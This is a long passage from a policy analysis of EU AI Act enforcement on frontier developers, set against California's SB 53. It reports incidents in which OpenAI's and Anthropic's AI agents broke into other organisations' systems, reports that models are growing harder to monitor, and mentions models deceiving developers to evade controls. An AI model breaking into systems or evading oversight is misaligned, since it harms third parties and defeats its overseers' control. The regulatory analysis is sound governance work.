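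Outsiders cannot check whether providers meet most of their duties, because the main documents go only to the regulator. The exception is the summary of training content, which providers must publish.

If the Commission had concluded in September 2025 that GPT-5 broke the rules, it could have told OpenAI so and asked for the missing documents, but it could not have demanded them, tested the model or imposed a fine. The Office had also promised signatories, including OpenAI, leeway for the first year.

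Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand the documents for GPT-5 and act on any continuing breach. It would have more trouble fining OpenAI for a breach that ended before those powers took effect. OpenAI now publishes summaries of training content, so if one was missing when GPT-5 launched, the most visible part of the problem may have been resolved. The Commission's publicly known questions to OpenAI have been about security and the incidents of 2026.

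### The requests of August 2026

The Office used its new powers within a month. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler. The Mondaq guide gives 29 August, which cannot be right, because a Commission spokesman had confirmed the requests by 26 August. He said the requests had gone to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

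There were two sets of questions. One went to developers of the most advanced models and covered:

- how they protect their models against physical, human and AI-related threats;
- how independent outsiders evaluate the models;
- how the company monitors a model once customers have it.

The other set, on copyright and training data, went to companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training content and had not taken part in the informal dialogues. They had to supply the summaries and explain how they comply with EU copyright law.

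The Mondaq guide says that this second set alone went to more than 30 companies, but that figure is almost certainly the total for both sets. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in an October interview that about ten companies had received the security questions and about 20 the copyright ones, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Her figures fit the spokesman's.

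Model developers had to answer the Office's letters, although the title "Simple request for information" makes this less clear. In EU enforcement, the recipient of a "simple" request may usually decline to answer but must not mislead if it does answer. The Mondaq guide describes this rule for the AI systems that the Office supervises. For general-purpose models, however, Article 91 requires the provider to supply what the Commission asks for, and Article 101 allows a fine if it does not. The news agency dpa's *KI-Angriffe*, based on the same interview with Virkkunen, also describes the requests to Chinese companies as binding.

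The Commission enclosed guidance with its questions on how outside evaluation should work. Virkkunen said the models have become so advanced that testing them takes great expertise and enough time. The guidance may matter more than the questions, because the Code's own wording on outside tests is loose. A developer that has received more specific guidance from its regulator will find it harder to argue that a short and shallow test was adequate.

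Not every advanced developer received a request. Virkkunen said that the Commission had been in close dialogue with some of them in recent months, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). A company can apparently avoid a formal letter by talking to the Office first, so the absence of a letter does not mean that the Office is satisfied. The Commission did not name the recipients at first, but in October Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies.

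Christoph had expected non-signatories to receive more requests and have to give more detail, because the Commission's guidelines say so, and he saw this as an incentive for Meta to sign. But OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies under the most visible pressure, have both signed the whole Code.

### OpenAI and Anthropic after the summer

The pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic comes from the incidents in which their agents broke into other organisations' systems. On 31 July, a Commission official left open whether the Commission would follow up "more formally" on what the two companies had disclosed (The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

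The Office followed up, but reports differ slightly on when and how. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Euronews reported on 14 October that the AI Office had sent requests about the incidents after judging the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. But the topics Virkkunen listed that week (security, external evaluation and monitoring) are those of the August letters. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* dates the questions about the break-ins to October, and KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* counts two requests to each company. The simplest explanation is that each company received the general security questions in August and a second letter about the incidents in October.

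The later questions were more pointed. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, how they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. To answer these questions, a developer has to explain what it changed after its security policy failed, rather than just send the policy.

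The Commission had the replies by 24 November, according to KultureGeek. In early December, Bloomberg cited unnamed sources saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision could slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson did not confirm the plan, saying only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

Bloomberg's sources also said the incidents could legally count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The main weakness of a case about incident reporting is that the break-ins caused little measurable harm. A case about risk assessment would avoid this problem because a developer can fail to assess a risk even if no one is harmed.

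OpenAI and Anthropic could reply that the Act exempts research and testing before release. The Code's broader wording would not be enough to rebut this, because the Commission can fine them only for breaking the Act. The Commission's best answer is that Article 55's duty to assess systemic risks extends to a model's development, which would make little sense if everything before release were exempt. The companies could still argue that the duty covers development only once the model has reached the market.

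The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, gives some idea of how quickly enforcement is likely to move. Its main duties for those platforms began in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months and later against TikTok, Meta and others, but none of these cases led to a fine in the first year, Christoph notes. At that speed, a fine for the incidents of 2026 would be unlikely before late 2027. Binding commitments could come sooner if the companies wanted to settle.

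### Who checks the answers

The whole AI Office has around 125 employees, according to The New Indian Express. The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. The Office has duties beyond evaluating those models, and this summer's amendment added the supervision of AI systems whose provider developed the underlying model and of AI built into very large online platforms.

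In May, five members of the European Parliament warned the Commission that the AI Office's resources did not match its tasks. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends that the Office have at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

The unit's 36 people could repeat developers' tests for all four of the Code's named risks on roughly 11 models a year. This estimate assumes that the tests for one risk take three people 15 working days, which is as long as SecureBio had with GPT-6.2 Astra. Testing one model for all four risks then takes 3 × 15 × 4 = 180 person-days. If each member of the unit works 220 days a year and spends a quarter of that time on testing, the unit has 36 × 220 ÷ 4 = 1,980 person-days a year for testing.

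The team size and the share of time are invented, but the result is about one model a year for each company that received the security questions. The unit could therefore probably make spot checks but not examine every release, assuming it can hire qualified people and developers give it access promptly. The New Indian Express reports that the EU took months to test Anthropic's Mythos, following US export control orders, and an EU official admitted that the same could happen again.

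The Office also gets outside help from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and from its lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Abate supports model testing and evaluation, among other things. The panel, which Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs, matters more legally because its alerts can trigger an evaluation and the Commission can appoint its members to carry one out. But the panel had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began, and its advisers cannot do the daily work of an equal number of employees.

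The AI Office's whistleblower tool, launched in late 2025, lets people who work with a model provider write to the Office anonymously in any EU language. The Office can ask follow-up questions through a secure inbox without learning who they are. Information from a well-placed employee could save the Office months of testing. The tool could also be useful in a case like the German wiki episode, which OpenAI officials reportedly chose not to disclose.

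People outside the companies that develop models have fewer ways to complain. The AI Office's public complaints tool does not accept complaints about model providers' duties under Articles 53 to 55. Companies that build products on a model can make these complaints through a separate channel. If a model breaks into the network of an organisation that does not build products on it, that organisation can use neither channel.

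### Is asking enough?

In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, think tanks and researchers argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to follow information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. The threat of a fine for misleading answers is weak if the Office cannot tell which answers are misleading.

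The argument for requests for information is that they change a company's behaviour before anyone checks the answers. A developer that must explain its monitoring in writing by a deadline, or risk a fine, needs someone inside the company who knows how it works. If nobody does, the company finds out before the regulator. The answer also stays on file, and a leaked message or later incident can show that it was false. The Mondaq guide already advises developers to keep incident records, risk assessments and cybersecurity documents that would withstand scrutiny. Christoph says platforms took the Digital Services Act more seriously once the Commission started asking questions.

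Requests probably improve the records companies keep, but the evidence that they improve safety is much weaker. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier says the rules have already forced developers to hand over information, but he declined to give details. Christoph warns that the system could produce paperwork that meets a legal requirement but contains nothing useful about safety. The second round of questions to OpenAI and Anthropic is a modest sign that this has not happened yet, since someone at the Office evidently knew what the companies had left out.

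The Office can make false answers risky by testing only some models, provided developers don't know which ones and the Office acts on what it finds. More staff would help with the testing, but acting on the results is partly a political decision. An EU official told AFP that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because Europe depends on their technology. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, wants the Commission to guarantee the Office political backing and operational independence as well as more technical staff.

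## How much of the change is due to EU law

The effect of EU law on a developer is the difference between what the developer did and what it would have done without the law. Nobody can observe the latter, and it is unusually hard to estimate here. Most large developers already had safety frameworks when the EU duties began. They also took part in drafting the Code, so a company's practice may match the Code because the company influenced the drafters. Since January 2026, California has also required many of the same documents from the same companies.

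Indirect evidence can still suggest whether EU law caused a change. Practices that companies already had in 2024 are unlikely to result from duties that began in August 2025. EU law is a much better explanation for practices that only the EU asks for and that companies adopted after the Code came out. Other evidence includes what companies that refused to sign the Code did, when companies published their documents, and the reasons they gave.

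### What developers did before the law

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 companies that had published a framework by December 2025, the same number METR (2025) had found in March. The total did not grow over those nine months, during which the Commission published the Code and the duties took effect. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) write in *International AI Safety Report* that the number more than doubled in 2025. On METR's count, nearly all of that growth must have come in the first three months.

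The 12 companies that had published frameworks by December 2025 include Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, which are unlikely to have acted mainly because of EU law. A better explanation is the promise to publish a framework that 16 companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Four more companies have since joined, but at least eight of the 20 had not published a framework by December 2025.

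The contents of the frameworks also had precedents. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, a report from an Oxford research group, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched the frameworks, model cards and other public documents of more than a dozen companies for passages relevant to each safety measure in the Code's third draft. For most measures, they found passages from at least five companies.

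That is a lot of precedent, but five companies out of more than a dozen is a minority, and a relevant passage can be much weaker than the measure it resembles. Stelling, Yang and colleagues say their report does not indicate legal compliance. Precedents were probably rarest for the measures that involve the regulator, since no company had been sending the AI Office a report on each model. SaferAI's low scores for company frameworks suggest that the Code's measures on unfamiliar risks, executive responsibility and risk tolerance also went beyond common practice.

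Companies don't always do what they promise, either. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined the eight commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies in 2023 and 2024. The paper scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find flaws, based on what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and Apple lowest at 13%.

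Companies got no credit for anything they kept secret, so the scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. This matters most for the protection of model weights, where the average score was 17%, or about eight of the 48 points available to the 16 companies across three indicators. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which later signed the whole Code, earned all of those points. The other 11 companies scored zero, including Meta, which refused to sign, and IBM and Cohere, which signed. The five companies that scored were already more open about their security than Meta before they signed, and anyone who later compares them with Meta could mistake this earlier difference for an effect of the Code.

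The White House study is the better measure of earlier practice because its evidence ends seven months before the EU duties began. By the time the Oxford report came out in July 2025, companies had been able to read drafts of the Code for eight months, so some of the precedents it found may have been preparation for EU law.

### Where the EU and American laws differ

The table compares California's law, SB 53, with the Code. It draws on the text of the statute in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), and on METR's comparison (2026). The last column is a judgement based on these texts.

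| Duty | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | Which asks for more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP; most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million | EU |
| Risks | CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and any others the company finds | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes by unsupervised models, and models evading control | EU |
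| Framework | Full text for the AI Office; public summary where necessary | Full text for the public, with justified redactions | EU on content, California on publicity |
| Release decision | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable | Explain how risk assessments enter the decision, and follow the framework | EU |
| Report on each model | Detailed report for the AI Office | Public summary of the risk assessments and their results | EU on content, California on publicity |
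| Outside testing | Required before release, with exceptions | Explain the approach to outside testing and say how far outsiders were involved | EU |
| Security | Must stop insiders and non-state attackers | Describe how the company protects unreleased weights | EU |
| Incidents | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Depends on the incident |
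| Internal use | Covered, though the reach of the Act is disputed | Send the state a summary of the risks, normally every three months | California |
| Staff who raise concerns | No retaliation; yearly notice of the policy | Legal protection for staff who manage these risks | Similar |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover, for breaking the Act | $1 million per violation | EU |

California mostly requires a company to describe its practices and follow that description, while the EU more often prescribes the practices themselves. Bringing in outside evaluators for every named risk therefore goes beyond what California requires, and publishing the whole framework goes beyond what the Code requires.

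California also covers one kind of incident that the Code largely misses. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get round controls, even if nobody is hurt, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

In principle, researchers could use the two compute thresholds to separate the laws' effects. The imaginary model with 200 billion parameters, at 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is above the EU's threshold and far below California's. If developers wrote full safety reports for models between the two thresholds, California's law could not have required those reports. But developers seldom publish their training compute, so outsiders can rarely tell which models are in this range.

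New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 cover the same companies and risks as California's law. Both take effect on 1 January 2027 and require companies to report incidents within 72 hours. New York also requires more detailed frameworks. From 2028, Illinois will require a yearly independent audit, which will check whether the company followed the required procedures but not whether its models are safe. Neither law required companies to do anything in 2025 or 2026, though companies may have been preparing for them.

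OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework combines EU and California rules. The four risk categories, the role of the Irish subsidiary and the rules for updating Model Reports come from the EU. In the update rules, OpenAI cites the Code's Appendix 2.2 and limits its commitment to models subject to the AI Act. The 30-day deadline for publishing changes and the reasons for them comes from California. OpenAI's definition of loss of control draws on both sources. It starts with the Code's wording, then adds California's list of conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

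OpenAI's promise to assess some internal uses of its models seems to come from California law rather than the EU's Code, although the Code also covers signatories' internal use. OpenAI limits the promise to risks from "circumventing oversight mechanisms", a phrase that appears almost word for word in the California statute. When METR revised its example framework in November 2025 to add California's requirements, one of the few new headings in the table of contents was for reports on the risks of internal use. The rest of the outline, which METR had written mainly from the Code, hardly needed to change.

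### Harmful manipulation as a test

Harmful manipulation is the best marker of EU influence because the Code names it and California's definition of catastrophic risk does not. That definition requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident of a listed kind. A model that helped a government swing an election would not qualify, though one that defrauded people of more than $1 billion without human oversight could, because the list includes theft by false pretense.

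The Commission was also planning to examine this risk itself. In spring 2025, the AI Office was preparing a €9.08 million tender for help with assessing systemic risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. One of the tender's six parts covered only harmful manipulation.

| Company | Earlier position | When harmful manipulation appears | What the company has published |
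|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tracked persuasion from December 2023; dropped it in April 2025 | 28 May 2026, in its legal framework | A definition, but no risk tiers |
| Google | Not in its framework | 22 September 2025, in its voluntary framework | A study with 610 participants |
| Anthropic | No threshold in its voluntary policy | By 23 July 2026, in its description of its compliance framework | A test of influence campaigns, in September 2026 |
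| xAI | Grouped risks as malicious use or loss of control in August 2025 | April 2026, in a system card | A separate assessment |

OpenAI provides the clearest evidence. Under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, it tracked four risks, including persuasion. It removed persuasion in the second version, three months before the final Code came out. In May 2026, OpenAI covered the subject again in a document it wrote to meet legal duties, and its definition uses the Code's phrase about the "strategic distortion" of human behaviour. OpenAI had chosen not to manage this risk through its framework, and no American law required it to address the risk again, so EU law is almost certainly the reason it did.

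But the change is small. EU law has led OpenAI to add a heading and a definition for manipulation, but there is little visible testing of it. Manipulation is not among the main risks tested in the GPT-6.2 system card. OpenAI also writes that "this risk tier" needs further research, although it has not defined a tier.

Google added the risk ten weeks after the Code came out and published real results two months later. This looks like a larger effect, but the evidence that the Code caused it is weaker. Google added the risk to its voluntary framework, where it had no obvious need to follow the Code, and it may have wanted to study persuasive chatbots for its own reasons.

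The date is less certain for Anthropic. When Anthropic announced its compliance framework in December 2025, its list of covered risks did not include manipulation. By July 2026, its Transparency Hub had almost the same sentence, with "harmful manipulation" added at the end of the list. Either Anthropic had expanded the public framework, or the first description was incomplete. As a signatory, it should have covered the risk in its confidential Framework all along.

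The Code is also the most likely reason the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 includes a test of influence campaigns. Anthropic's voluntary policy gives it no reason to run one. The May 2026 card for Opus 4.8 lists the subjects of Anthropic's evaluations under that policy as chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and misalignment. The Opus 5.5 test used a model trained not to refuse, as the Code's rule on elicitation suggests. However, Anthropic says it also studies election integrity outside its voluntary policy, so it might have run a similar test without the Code.

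xAI's new heading appeared eight months after its first framework as a signatory. If the Code was the cause, it worked slowly, and xAI may only have rearranged tests that it was already running.

In all four cases, the company added the subject to its public documents, or restored it, after the final Code was published, and American law does not explain the change. The companies differed in how much testing they then did.

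### Meta, xAI and the full signatories

Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, complaining that it would hold back innovation and that Europe had taken "the wrong path on AI" (Euronews, 2025). On 31 July, xAI announced that it would sign only the Safety and Security chapter (Outlook Business, *Elon Musk’s xAI Commits to EU's AI Act Safety Chapter*, 2025). It rejected the rest as "overreach" (TechInformed).

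Anthropic had announced on 21 July that it would sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (CADE, *Anthropic to sign EU’s General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). It wrote that the Code advances transparency, safety and accountability, which it had long championed, and that the Frameworks the Code requires build on its own Responsible Scaling Policy. By signing, Anthropic was therefore partly endorsing its own idea, and signing also meant that competitors had to do something similar.

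Meta refused to sign the Code, but its safety reporting still grew between Llama 4 and Muse Spark, as the signatories' did. If signing had a large effect on what companies publish, Meta should have fallen behind the signatories after August 2025, and it did not obviously do so.

Comparing Meta with the signatories of the EU's Code of Practice can only show the effect of signing, since Article 55 of the AI Act and California's law also apply to Meta. If the Act led every developer to write more, Meta's reports would have grown too, and the comparison would wrongly suggest that EU law had no effect.

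The sample is also too small to show whether signing made a difference. Only six full signatories matter much for frontier safety. Suppose somebody ranked the safety reports of these six and Meta, which did not sign. If signing made no difference and every order were equally likely, Meta would come last one time in seven, or about 14% of the time. Even a last place for Meta would therefore not meet the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The companies also chose whether to sign, and the White House scores suggest that they already differed.

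xAI doesn't help much as a comparison because it accepted the whole chapter on safety. For this purpose it belongs with the signatories. It does show how much they can differ, since xAI's policy of August 2025 was looser on release decisions than the Code.

The Chinese developers are no better as a control group. None of them had signed, but some of their models may fall below the compute threshold, and the EU's systemic-risk duties would not apply to those models unless the Commission designated them. A lack of safety documents would then not show what effect the duties have.

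### Dates and the companies' own explanations

xAI published its framework on 20 August 2025 and Google published its own on 22 September, after the EU duties began but before California enacted SB 53 on 29 September. This timing slightly favours the EU as an explanation, but legislators had introduced the California bill in January, so both companies could anticipate it.

Anthropic's compliance framework, by contrast, seems to have been prompted by California law. Anthropic published it on 19 December 2025, four and a half months after the EU duties began and 13 days before California's took effect, under the title *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025). This explanation for the timing is plausible because California requires companies to publish a framework and the EU generally does not.

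Anthropic wrote that much of the framework "reflects an evolution of practices we've followed for years", and that the new law formalises what responsible developers already do voluntarily. If that is right, the document became public because of California law, most of its contents came from earlier practice, and a few additions came from EU law.

The timing of OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework fits EU law better than California's. It appeared on 28 May 2026, five months after California's law took effect and two months before the Commission could impose fines. OpenAI says it wrote the document to explain how it meets its legal obligations, and it names California's law before the EU Code. It says its approach also draws on METR's original proposal for responsible scaling policies and on industry best practice.

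A developer that says it was already doing everything the law requires looks responsible and gives legislators less reason to ask for more. Anthropic had publicly endorsed California's SB 53, so it had a reason to credit that law. Company statements like these are more useful as evidence when they go against the company's interest or when another document confirms them. The California legislature confirmed part of Anthropic's account in the findings at the start of SB 53, which say that the major developers had already made published frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported enough (AGORA).

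### A large effect, or old practice made compulsory?

The strongest reason to think that EU law has had a large effect is that most of the effect would be out of public view. The Code requires companies to write detailed reports that only the AI Office reads. American law requires nothing comparable to the Model Report, and a company that has to defend a release decision to a regulator may test more carefully before deciding. On this view, the changes in public documents are a by-product of much more work inside the companies.

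The size of the penalties also suggests that EU law has more influence than California's. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine under the AI Act is €600 million, against $1 million per violation in California. Ignoring exchange rates, a 1-in-600 chance of the maximum EU fine has the same expected cost as one certain fine at California's maximum. EU rules can also influence companies and governments elsewhere. CSET suggested in 2025 that the Code might indicate which practices will shape global expectations for frontier AI.

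These arguments show only that a large effect is possible. A Model Report could contain important new tests, or it could just compile tests that the company would have run anyway. The Commission had no power to impose fines before August 2026, and most of the documents discussed here are older than that, so the threat of fines can't explain much about them unless companies were acting in anticipation.

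The opposing view is that the law mainly made existing practice compulsory. Williams and Freund describe company frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank CSIS, found a similar pattern among American states, where the most demanding bills failed and more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Together with the Oxford report, this is good evidence that legislators initially took ideas from companies. The view is clearly right about the basic practices of writing frameworks, setting risk thresholds and publishing test results.

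Comparing companies' practices before and after the law is misleading if voluntary practice would have changed anyway. OpenAI tracked four risks in 2023, including persuasion, and three in 2025, without persuasion. Its 2026 legal framework again has four, including manipulation. Comparing only 2023 with 2026 would suggest that the law had changed nothing, but without the law there would probably still be three. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause is another sign that companies can weaken voluntary promises as competition grows. A law that prevents this has an effect even if practices look the same before and after.

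The White House commitments show the risk of having no such law. Wang and colleagues criticise them because nobody set up a way to monitor whether companies kept their promises. They recommend that companies report after six months on what they did for each commitment, partly to show whether they made changes they would not have made otherwise. A similar report to the AI Office, giving the date each practice began, would be better evidence of whether EU law caused the changes than any comparison of public documents.

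### Did the industry weaken the Code?

Some critics think the Code fits existing practice so well because the companies made sure it would. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that investigate corporate lobbying, made this argument in spring 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the two groups found that large technology companies had privileged access to the drafting and used it to weaken the text.

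The investigators' main evidence is the separate workshops for model providers. Nearly half of the organisations invited were US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. About 350 organisations representing civil society, academics and European businesses had fewer chances to take part and learned little about what the providers discussed. The investigators also describe a coordinated message that the Code was regulatory overreach and would stifle innovation, and reported US government pressure on the Commission.

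The Commission replied that all participants had equal opportunities to engage. Google made the opposite complaint, that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" the model developers. Both complaints may be accurate, because a company can be outnumbered in a plenary session with hundreds of participants and still have more influence in a small workshop where the drafters want to know what is technically possible.

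*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, confirms that model providers had more than ten workshops and that all the Western frontier developers took part. It also says that nine experts in AI risk management ran the process and that METR and the research institute RAND contributed. The share of US companies in the provider workshops is not very suspicious by itself, since most of the leading providers are American. Access does not prove that the companies got what they asked for.

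The text partly supports the critics. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 commitments for systemic-risk models, while the final Code has ten. The third draft also left out key performance indicators, which could have given outsiders fixed measures of success, and said that none should be expected in the final version. The AI Office also lost the possible role, included in the first draft, of testing models before release.

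None of this is conclusive. Drafters can reduce 16 commitments to ten by merging them, and according to the third draft, sharper reporting commitments replaced the indicators. The final Code also kept several requirements that companies had good reason to resist. Companies must hold back a model with unacceptable risks whatever their competitors do, admit outside evaluators, and report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Meta's refusal to sign also suggests that the industry did not get everything it wanted, although Meta might have had political reasons or objected mainly to the chapters on copyright and transparency.

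Companies probably influenced the Code considerably but did not control it. This affects how to read the Oxford report. If lobbying removed measures that no company already followed, the remaining measures would naturally have many precedents, and EU law would look less important than it might have been with a stronger text. Comparing the drafts shows what was removed, but finding out why would also require records of what companies said in the provider workshops, which other participants complained they could not follow.
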